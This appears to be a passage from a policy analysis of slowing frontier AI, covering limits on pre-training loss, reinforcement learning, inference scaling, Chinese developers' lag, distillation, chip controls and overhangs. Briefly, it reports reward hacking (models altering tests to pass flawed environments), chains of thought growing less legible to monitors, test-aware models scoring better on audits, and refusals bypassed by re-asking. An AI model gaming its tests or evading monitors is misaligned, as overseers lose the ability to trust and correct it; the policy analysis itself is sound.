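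Reinforcement learning gave models an initial boost and also sped up later progress. Epoch AI found that reasoning models scored higher from the start and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. In a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that each leading company had one such speedup. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. But Anthropic's pre-training was also improving faster by early 2026, so its speedup may have had more than one cause.

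### The pull toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan also fears a limit on loss would make AI less safe. According to 机器之心, he expects companies would respond by applying very intense reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They might even move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

In reinforcement learning, a model practices on sets of automatically scored tasks called environments. If a scoring rule has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it. For instance, a model that has to make a program pass its tests may learn to alter the tests. Kaplan calls this habit score-seeking, and more intense training strengthens it. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

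By contrast, Kaplan thinks a stronger base model learns more general lessons from alignment training. He cites automated audits of four Claude models that went through the same round of post-training. A lower score means less misaligned behavior. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary. Fable 5.2, the model most aware of being tested, may have behaved better because it recognized the audits. The comparison also varies the base model while keeping the round of post-training the same. To test his fear directly, researchers would have to give one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning and measure how its behavior changes.

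Few such measurements exist. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, notes that the debate over why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. It introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make those traits more common.

OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that stronger pre-training makes models harder to monitor. It has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic has similarly found that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the content of its chain of thought when asked to. Kaplan accepts all this but expects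 monitors to improve too, because developers can build them from the same stronger base models.

Kaplan and Pachocki could both be right about the danger each emphasizes. A company that freezes pre-training and doubles its reinforcement learning may get a model whose reasoning is easier to read but which is more likely to cheat. Anthropic's six-week delay also restricts only pre-training, but the company moved staff from reinforcement learning to safety work at the same time. Other companies might not do this if the only limit were on loss.

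### More inference for each task

Developers can also get better results from an existing model by letting it reason longer, or by having it attempt the same task many times and keeping the best answer. Caputo warned in 2025 that companies were turning to longer reasoning as the gains from pre-training slowed, and that this shift would weaken laws that use the size of pre-training runs to decide whom to regulate.

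Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a computer can check whether a solution is correct. If the attempts are independent, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^*k*. This is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. With a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, a 10,000-token attempt takes about 8 × 10^15 operations. Together, 300 attempts take less than a ten-millionth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

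Having a model make many attempts and keeping the best works well when checking is easy, as it is for a computer-verified proof or a program meant to break into a system. It works less well for a long business plan, because nobody can quickly pick the best of 300 versions. A model also tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not independent. If its chance of success on each attempt is one in a billion, hundreds of attempts will hardly help.

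Cost limits how widely a developer can use extra inference as a substitute. It can afford 300 attempts at one important problem, but not 300 times as much work for every customer. More inference can therefore make an ability available for a few valuable tasks well before it becomes cheap enough for everyone. For some risks, a few tasks are enough. A criminal group needs only one successful attack on a bank, and a company trying to automate its research can concentrate its inference on the most promising experiments.

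### Why training and use are hard to separate

A rule could try to close these gaps by limiting reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. But reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, which must attempt each task before the software can score the attempt and adjust the weights.

Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so generation makes up a quarter of the operations if the model learns from every attempt. If the developer generates eight attempts for each one the model learns from, that share rises to 73%. Generation also tends to use chips less efficiently than training does, so its share of chip time can be even larger.

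The chips that generate attempts can also be far from those that adjust the weights. The generating chips need an up-to-date copy of the model, and they send back text and scores. An inspector who found a data center where a model was solving programming problems would have trouble telling what the solutions were for. The company might be serving customers, running a round of reinforcement learning, or producing text to pre-train its next model. It could also decide later to train on answers it had produced for customers.

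This is a problem for California's law and for the treaty by Scher and colleagues, both of which cover reinforcement learning. Regulators may miss most of the work if they count only the operations that adjust weights, but counting all inference that might contribute to training would require them to examine a company's ordinary business.

A company can make the distinction from its own records. OpenAI did so in August 2026, when it held back its largest reinforcement learning runs and kept its products available. Outsiders would need access to the same records and a definition that a company could not easily get around.

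In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for limits on the compute that companies spend on improving AI. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be simplest and hardest to evade. They prefer to exempt some safety research and some work on products, so that companies can put their remaining compute to good use and outsiders keep their access to models. In doubtful cases they would count an activity as improving AI, because they consider it worse to exempt an activity wrongly than to count one wrongly. They would also ignore work that takes little compute, which keeps the rule manageable but would miss a small experiment that leads to a much better algorithm.

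### Why the base model still matters

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does right. If a model succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing a success to learn from. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the chance is about 0.6%. Developers can partly get around this with easier practice tasks or partial credit. But a stronger base model succeeds more often from the start, so pre-training and reinforcement learning are partly complements.

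Ord has argued that reinforcement learning also gives poor returns on compute. One reason is that a model learns little from each attempt. In pre-training, it gets a correct answer for every token, which at a loss of 0.9 carries about 1.3 bits of information, so 10,000 tokens carry about 13,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token attempt that is graded only as a pass or fail gives the model at most one bit. That bit may be more useful, since it concerns success at a whole task rather than the next token, but it takes a great deal of compute to obtain.

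Companies could also expand reinforcement learning at first without much more compute, because they had done so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a developer can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total. Once it takes as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A company at that point would find it much harder to repeat a gain like the one from GPT-4o to o3 just by using more compute.

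Older research also supports the importance of pre-training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, as long as they shared the same data source, method of splitting text and network design. But these models had not gone through the intense reinforcement learning that separates o3 from GPT-4o, so the finding mainly shows that loss is a good measure of a model's ability before post-training.

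Kaplan's own figures for 2026 also suggest that better base models mattered. 机器之心 gives a loss and a score for each of seven Claude models from June to November.

| Model | Pre-training loss (Anthropic's scale) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
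| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Models with lower loss almost always scored higher, with a correlation of about −0.95 between loss and score, though the August model scored below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. Seven models is a small sample. Some of the gain also probably came from better post-training, which Anthropic was presumably improving over the same months. Still, loss correlated with ability far more closely within one company in 2026 than it did when OpenAI was first learning to train reasoning models.

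### How much of a delay developers can recover

These figures give a rough estimate of *s*, the share of a delay that a developer makes up at other stages. Anthropic's best score rose by 16.4 points in about five months, from Fable 5 in June to the internal model in November. Two earlier periods suggest how much it might have gained without better pre-training. Between June 2024 and February 2025, the Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss, or 6.6 points per five months. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose by 4.7 points in about two months with hardly any change in loss, or about 12 points per five months.

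By this estimate, Anthropic could have made 40% to 70% of its recent progress with pre-training frozen. A six-month freeze would delay its next level of ability by about two to three and a half months. Its actual six-week delay would set it back two to four weeks, or somewhat more because it also moved people out of reinforcement learning.

The true share could easily lie outside this range. It would be lower if the returns to reinforcement learning are already shrinking, and a long freeze would probably make them shrink further. It would be higher if the company used the chips and staff freed from pre-training to improve its models in other ways. OpenAI's models improved quickly for almost three years while its pre-training loss barely changed, which suggests the share could be higher.

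Better algorithms could also raise the share. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies would use a pause in pre-training to find better ways to train. Under a limit on loss, they could not use these discoveries to build a stronger base model, but they could reach the permitted loss with less compute and use the compute they save for reinforcement learning.

Larsen and colleagues describe the most serious way a limit could fail. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers. That system could then most likely help build still more capable ones, even if every company respected the limit on loss. If this is right, *s* could come close to 1 just when a delay would be most valuable. No published evidence settles the question, because outsiders cannot see how much the leading companies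 still gain from each additional round of post-training.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit on loss, even a simple one that would stop companies from training any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. A company could easily game the measure, since a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but is almost as useful as before. They expect an independent body to notice the worst tricks and improve the rule over time. The limit neglects post-training, which they consider a reason to add more rules rather than reject this one, unless a weak limit leads companies or governments to think the problem is solved. They judge that risk smaller than the benefit of having a first standard to build on.

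They would be much more enthusiastic if the limit also covered research on pre-training algorithms, so that companies did not build up a stock of unused improvements. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim on LessWrong, goes further and calls restrictions on creating highly capable models a fundamentally bad way to slow AI. He would rather limit the compute companies spend on AI research, because they could then gain less by moving effort from pre-training to another stage.

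## Whether other developers fill the gap

A restriction on training can hold back every company it covers and still fail, because a developer it doesn't cover may build the same dangerous model. Premise 4 of the argument for slowing training assumes that no other developer will do this. If the United States slowed its own companies, the developers best placed to fill the gap would mostly be Chinese, and many of them publish their models' weights. The length of the delay depends on how far behind these developers are and whether they can keep up their pace once the leaders slow down.

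### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap averaged 8 points on the ECI, Epoch's combined benchmark score, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

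For example, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). Going by these scores alone, closed models had passed K2.6's level at least five months before it came out.

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it outscored the closed model in at least 5% of these estimates. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Even that may be too short, since open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare their models for. A LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models*, put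 the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

Chinese models, open or not, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4, from another Chinese developer, about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two it had reason to believe were not in the model's training data.

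The lag in hacking ability matters more for a restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with earlier closed ones in mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu), performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. By October 2026, Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3, which trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on a separate cyber index, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

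| Source | Followers measured | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | ECI | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | ECI | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
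| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 |

One model can be level with the frontier in one field and far behind in another. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

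A week later the British and American testing institutes published a much less flattering result in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

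Followers therefore generally lag the leaders by about six to eight months, though some lags are shorter and some longer. All these figures compare released models, so the followers are further behind the leaders' unreleased ones.

### Why open release cannot be undone

Once a follower publishes a model's weights, the leaders' restraint no longer limits access to that model's abilities. AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to limit misuse by monitoring and banning users, as a company that sells access can, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users who have the weights can often reverse that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, AISI's testers got past these refusals without reversing the training, by asking again.

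Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a cluster of sixteen H100s could go unregistered. Its 1.28 terabytes of memory would hold even the largest open models, which take up about one terabyte. If a developer shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might still stop them from spreading, though they could not easily prove that they had.

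However, open release does not give everyone the same power. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running a large model at scale still requires specialized hardware that most people cannot afford. Governments could intervene where that hardware is concentrated. This would help against an operation that runs thousands of copies at once, but would do little against a criminal group that needs only one copy.

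### Cheaper abilities and a moving frontier

Better methods help both followers and leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the resources it already has, so those with the most compute tend to reach new abilities first.

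Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and training methods become ten times as efficient for both. The follower can now build a model that used to take 10^26 FLOP, which is the access effect. The leader can build one that would have taken 10^27, which is the performance effect, so it keeps its tenfold lead in effective compute. Kryś and colleagues expect leaders to keep this advantage because they can quickly adopt any useful method that smaller developers invent.

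The access effect is visible in prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

A cap on the leader's training changes this balance. The performance effect stops at the cap, because the leader may not build the more capable model that better methods have made possible. The access effect continues, so other developers approach the same limit, and any not bound by the cap can then pass it. How soon they do so depends partly on the rate of algorithmic progress and partly on how much of that progress comes from leading developers.

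### How dependence changes the delay

A toy model makes this clearer. The leader slows to half its normal speed, and the followers start six months behind. Four assumptions keep the arithmetic simple:

- Progress is one quantity, counted in months of work at the leader's normal speed.
- Before the slowdown, followers move as fast as the leader, so the gap is steady.
- A fixed share of the followers' progress depends on how fast the leader is moving. The rest is their own.
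- The leader returns to full speed when the followers draw level.

If the followers are fully independent, they keep going at full speed, gain half a month on the leader every month, and catch up after 12 months. In that time the leader has made only six months of progress, so the frontier is six months behind where it would otherwise have been.

If half of the followers' progress depends on the leader, they slow to three-quarters of their normal speed. They gain only a quarter of a month on the leader each month, so they need 24 months to catch up, by which time the frontier is 12 months late. If all their progress depends on the leader, they also slow to half speed and never catch up.

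In general, let *g* be the followers' lag in months, *r* the leader's speed as a share of normal, and *d* the share of the followers' progress that depends on the leader. Each month the followers gain (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) months on the leader, so they catch up after *g* / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)) months. Until then, the frontier slips 1 − *r* months each month, so the total delay is *g* / (1 − *d*) months.

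| Dependent share of followers' progress | Months to catch up if the leader halves its speed | Months to catch up if the leader stops | Delay to the frontier, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 25% | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 75% | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 100% | Never | Never | Grows for as long as the slowdown lasts |

The formula for the delay does not include the leader's speed, so a complete halt postpones the frontier no longer than half speed does. With a complete halt, the followers catch up in half the time. Under the formula, the delay can exceed the nearest rival's lag only if that rival depends on the leader.

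When a single American company slows down, the delay is much shorter. Its closest rivals are at most a few months behind and do frontier research of their own. If the lag is three months and the rivals depend on that company for 20% of their progress, the frontier is delayed by less than four months.

The assumption about dependence is the weakest. Followers copy models that already exist, and the leader's current models would still be better than theirs for some time after a slowdown. Followers might therefore keep advancing at full speed until they had almost caught up, and match the leader after 12 months even if they depended heavily on it. If so, they would then slow down because they had no better models to copy, and would find it hard to overtake the leader.

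### What followers take from the leaders

Chinese developers have made advances of their own. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that publishing their models and code lets them innovate close to the frontier despite having little compute. DeepSeek, for instance, developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs, and a simpler form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task.

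Developers can get strong results from limited hardware. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 after a training run of about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. That score is close to the 150.0 that GPT-5 had reached five months earlier with perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about ten times the compute, though that estimate is speculative. It is unclear from these figures how much of the saving in compute came from Moonshot's own ideas.

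Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably don't make up the difference by out-innovating them. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with more compute can test more ideas. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Many of the biggest innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI or Google.

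Followers can also copy a method once they know it works. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers built similar models within months, some with several times less compute. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the whole history of language models as a cycle in which one company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and catch up.

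Copying takes time because a follower must still work out the details and run the training. Epoch AI notes that Z.ai and another Chinese company, MiniMax, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They could avoid using most of that experimental compute if copying were easy. American companies also get ideas from what Chinese companies publish.

Distillation is the most direct form of dependence. DeepSeek, for example, distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen models. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science.

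A distilled model can be very good at what its teacher demonstrated and weak elsewhere. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he described an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Both accusers have reasons to stress the point, since Anthropic competes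 with these companies and the White House was defending its export controls.

The dates also limit how much Fable can have contributed. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks with the released model. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in post-training, but by then it had probably done most or all of the pre-training for K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so poorly at writing exploits. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, so they would have given Moonshot few examples to learn from.

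By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defenses against distillation, and the US government had restricted access to chips abroad. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures were delaying Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and holding up work at DeepSeek. Chinese developers evidently rely on American models or chips to some extent. But both measures came at about the same time, so the delays don't show how much distillation alone had contributed to their progress.

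Stealing a model's weights would give a follower the leader's whole advantage at once. The public accusations against Moonshot concern distillation and chips, not stolen weights, so theft is better treated as a risk than as an explanation for the progress so far. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project consider the risk serious, because American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government.

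### Access to chips

Chinese developers also depend on the United States for hardware. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Chinese-made chips do not yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee.

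Many Chinese companies have therefore used Nvidia chips in other countries. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with GB300 chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to Chinese firms. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule as part of a wider crackdown on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on.

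Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to at least 12 months if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast assumes the worst case, and a company hurt by a rule has a reason to emphasize the damage. Release frequency is also an imperfect measure of progress, because a model that takes twice as long may be a bigger improvement.

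If the forecast is right and other Chinese developers are in the same position, the toy model gives a very different result. Losing the chips would halve the followers' speed whatever the leader did. A leader that also slowed to half speed would keep its six-month lead, even against followers that copied nothing. Chip controls could therefore allow a longer domestic slowdown. Without them, a slowdown might even help the followers, because cloud companies could rent Chinese developers the chips that American developers no longer needed for training.

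Slowing one follower isn't enough. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open model for hacking in June 2026, Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and another Z.ai model led Epoch AI's index in October. The relevant lag is that of the leading follower at the time, so one company with enough chips could keep it short.

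Chip controls may also become less effective over time. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about the longer run, when China may make better chips or obtain more through smuggling and rental. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening. Kryś and colleagues warn that training spread over many sites could also make it harder for governments to monitor who is building large models.

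### The objection that China will win

The most common political objection to slowing American AI is that China would take the lead. On this view, dangerous models would still appear, and an authoritarian government would have the most influence over how people used them. American companies would also lose the power to set an example, because customers and governments would turn to whoever had the best models. Barnett, who wants governments to be able to restrain AI, agrees that a country acting alone risks falling behind.

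AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that slowing the American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. The group puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

In the toy model, if China is six months behind and would take a year to catch up, half of its progress depends on American progress. The share would be two-thirds with a four-month lag and one-third with an eight-month lag. These figures only restate the forecasters' judgment, and the group favors slowing down. But the judgment fits the evidence that Chinese developers both innovate and copy. A year would be too long an estimate if followers could keep learning at full speed from existing models.

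The AI Futures Project also argues that American companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them. They would have to do so early, because a large training run takes months. If the United States stopped, China needed a year to catch up, and the first new American model took three months to train, the United States would have to restart within nine months to avoid being overtaken. It would also need to know how good China's unreleased models were, which is much harder to find out than how good its products are.

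Racing might not protect the American lead. If companies build very capable models before they can secure them, Chinese spies could steal them soon afterwards. The group thinks that slowing development while improving security as fast as possible could leave the United States further ahead once AI surpasses human abilities. This argument depends on companies using the time for security, as Anthropic says it is doing during its six-week delay.

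China might also slow down voluntarily, since its leaders have their own reasons to want AI to be safe. Even if China did not slow down at first, the United States would gain experience with inspections, which could later help with an international agreement. It is hard to say how likely this is, and the case for a short domestic slowdown does not depend on it.

Amodei, who shares the concern about authoritarian states raised in the objection, would combine a slowdown with strict export controls and talks with China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills to tighten chip controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially if Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but the toy model also supports this combination, because a leader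 that slows down keeps its advantage for longer if its followers cannot continue at full speed.

These replies defend only a short slowdown, perhaps a year. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing can gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain several years or even decades. In its illustrative example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of AI systems irreversibly taking control, and careful regulation could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These numbers show why even advocates of acting alone would much prefer that China slow down too.

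## Whether a delay lasts

A restriction might hold back every leading developer for a year and still achieve little if they made up the lost time as soon as it ended. Chips, research ideas and money can all accumulate while developers wait. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which the leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

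### What builds up during a restriction

Unused chips are the simplest kind of overhang. A pause on large training runs does not stop companies from buying hardware, so they can start a much larger run when the pause ends. Unused algorithms also build up when researchers keep finding better methods but are not allowed to apply them at full scale.

The gains from more compute and better methods multiply. Suppose the compute used for frontier models would have doubled every six months, as it did in the past, and methods improve threefold each year. After a one-year pause, a developer could train with 12 times the effective compute of its last run.

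Trained models can also accumulate if developers keep building them but must wait to release them. AI Impacts notes that companies can keep learning from training even when they are not allowed to deploy the results. The public might then receive several generations of progress at once. A pause in training has the opposite effect, because it gives people time to find uses for the models they already have. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argues that support for pacing may be sincere, but that pacing would also suit the leading companies, which could use the time to reduce overhangs caused by rapid model advances.

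| Restriction | What builds up |
|---|---|
| Pause or cap on training runs | Chips and algorithms |
| Limit on pre-training loss | Pre-training algorithms, and chips that post-training does not absorb |
| Limit on the share of compute spent on improving AI | Chips that companies can move back from other work |
| Limit on algorithm research alone | Chips and money |
| Delay between training and release | Trained models |

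Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some sort of overhang. One exception is a policy that makes computing power more expensive, since it leaves no stock of cheap chips to use when the policy ends. This is one reason AI Impacts considers it far too strong to say that slowing AI always leads to faster progress later.

### A twelve-month pause, worked through

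The effect of catching up is easier to see with numbers. In this example, training stops for 12 months starting in month 0, and capability then grows at twice its old speed until it regains the trend. Each level of capability is labeled by the month in which it would have appeared without the pause.

Under these assumptions, a level due in month *L* arrives in month 12 + *L*/2. A level due in month 12 arrives in month 18, six months late. A level due in month 24 arrives on time, so developers are back on trend by then. Every level due before then arrives late, but the gaps between levels are halved, so two levels that would have come six months apart come three months apart.

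The pause therefore gives people 12 more months with the month-0 models but halves their time with each later generation. If a dangerous ability was due in month 12, they gain 12 months with the older models and lose six with the newer ones.

If safety depends on useful time before the dangerous ability appears, a pause is worse than no pause when the months lost are worth more in total than the months gained. The last column shows how valuable a lost month must be for the pause to be worse.

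| Dangerous ability due in month | Arrives in month | Months gained with the models of month 0 | Months lost with later models | A pause is worse if a lost month is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 4 gained months |
| 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 2 gained months |
| 18 | 21 | 12 | 9 | 1.3 gained months |
| 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 1 gained month |

A pause shortly before AI gains a dangerous ability is hard to regret, even if developers catch up quickly afterward. A pause two years before that point only gives researchers more time early on and less time later, which is a bad trade if they learn more from stronger models.

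In general, if capability grows at *m* times its old speed after a pause of *P* months, people gain *P* months and lose *L* × (1 − 1/*m*) months, as long as *L* falls before capability returns to its old trend. With no catch-up, *m* is 1 and they lose nothing. If developers could catch up instantly, a level due in month 12 would still arrive in month 12.

The rule leaves out some possible harms. Developers might overshoot the old trend, so that later abilities arrive early. A careful company that pauses alone might also lose its lead to a careless one.

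A restriction that lets some progress continue leaves less to catch up on. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same pre-training loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. That is near the middle of the 40% to 70% range that Anthropic's figures suggested for progress without better pre-training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for closed models under an actual limit.

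If it did hold, a one-year limit on loss would leave developers about 5.8 months behind the trend, compared with 12 months for a full pause. If they then progressed at twice the old speed, they would return to the trend shortly before month 18 and reach the level due in month 12 about three months late. The limit would cause a smaller jump than a full pause, but would delay progress only about half as long.

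### How much ground developers could regain

Nobody knows the right value of *m*. AI Impacts breaks the problem into four questions. Would a company that resumes large runs catch up, or only continue at its old rate? Would the restriction end suddenly or gradually? How does AI progress affect further AI progress? How bad is fast progress after a delay?

For the first question, the essay suggests imagining a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and a company with enough chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, the company also needs the years of research and practice in between. For example, a 10^28 FLOP training run should go better if the developer did a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. AI Impacts expects something between full catch-up and none.

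Feedback loops make full catch-up after a pause less likely. Better models attract customers, investors and researchers, and they help write the next generation's code. A pause weakens all of these effects. The help with code has become important in 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. During a training pause, Anthropic's researchers would keep their current AI assistants but would not get stronger ones, so they would produce fewer new methods than they would without the pause.

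Research on compute suggests the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. The paper assumes that spending on compute also drives better algorithms. Under that assumption, because task length and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, slower growth in compute would slow the growth in task length proportionally. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, agents would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the past trend implies.

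Such a long delay would be hard to make up in a few months. But the model rules out the possibility that worries many supporters of a slowdown, that AI systems will rapidly improve their own software without more hardware.

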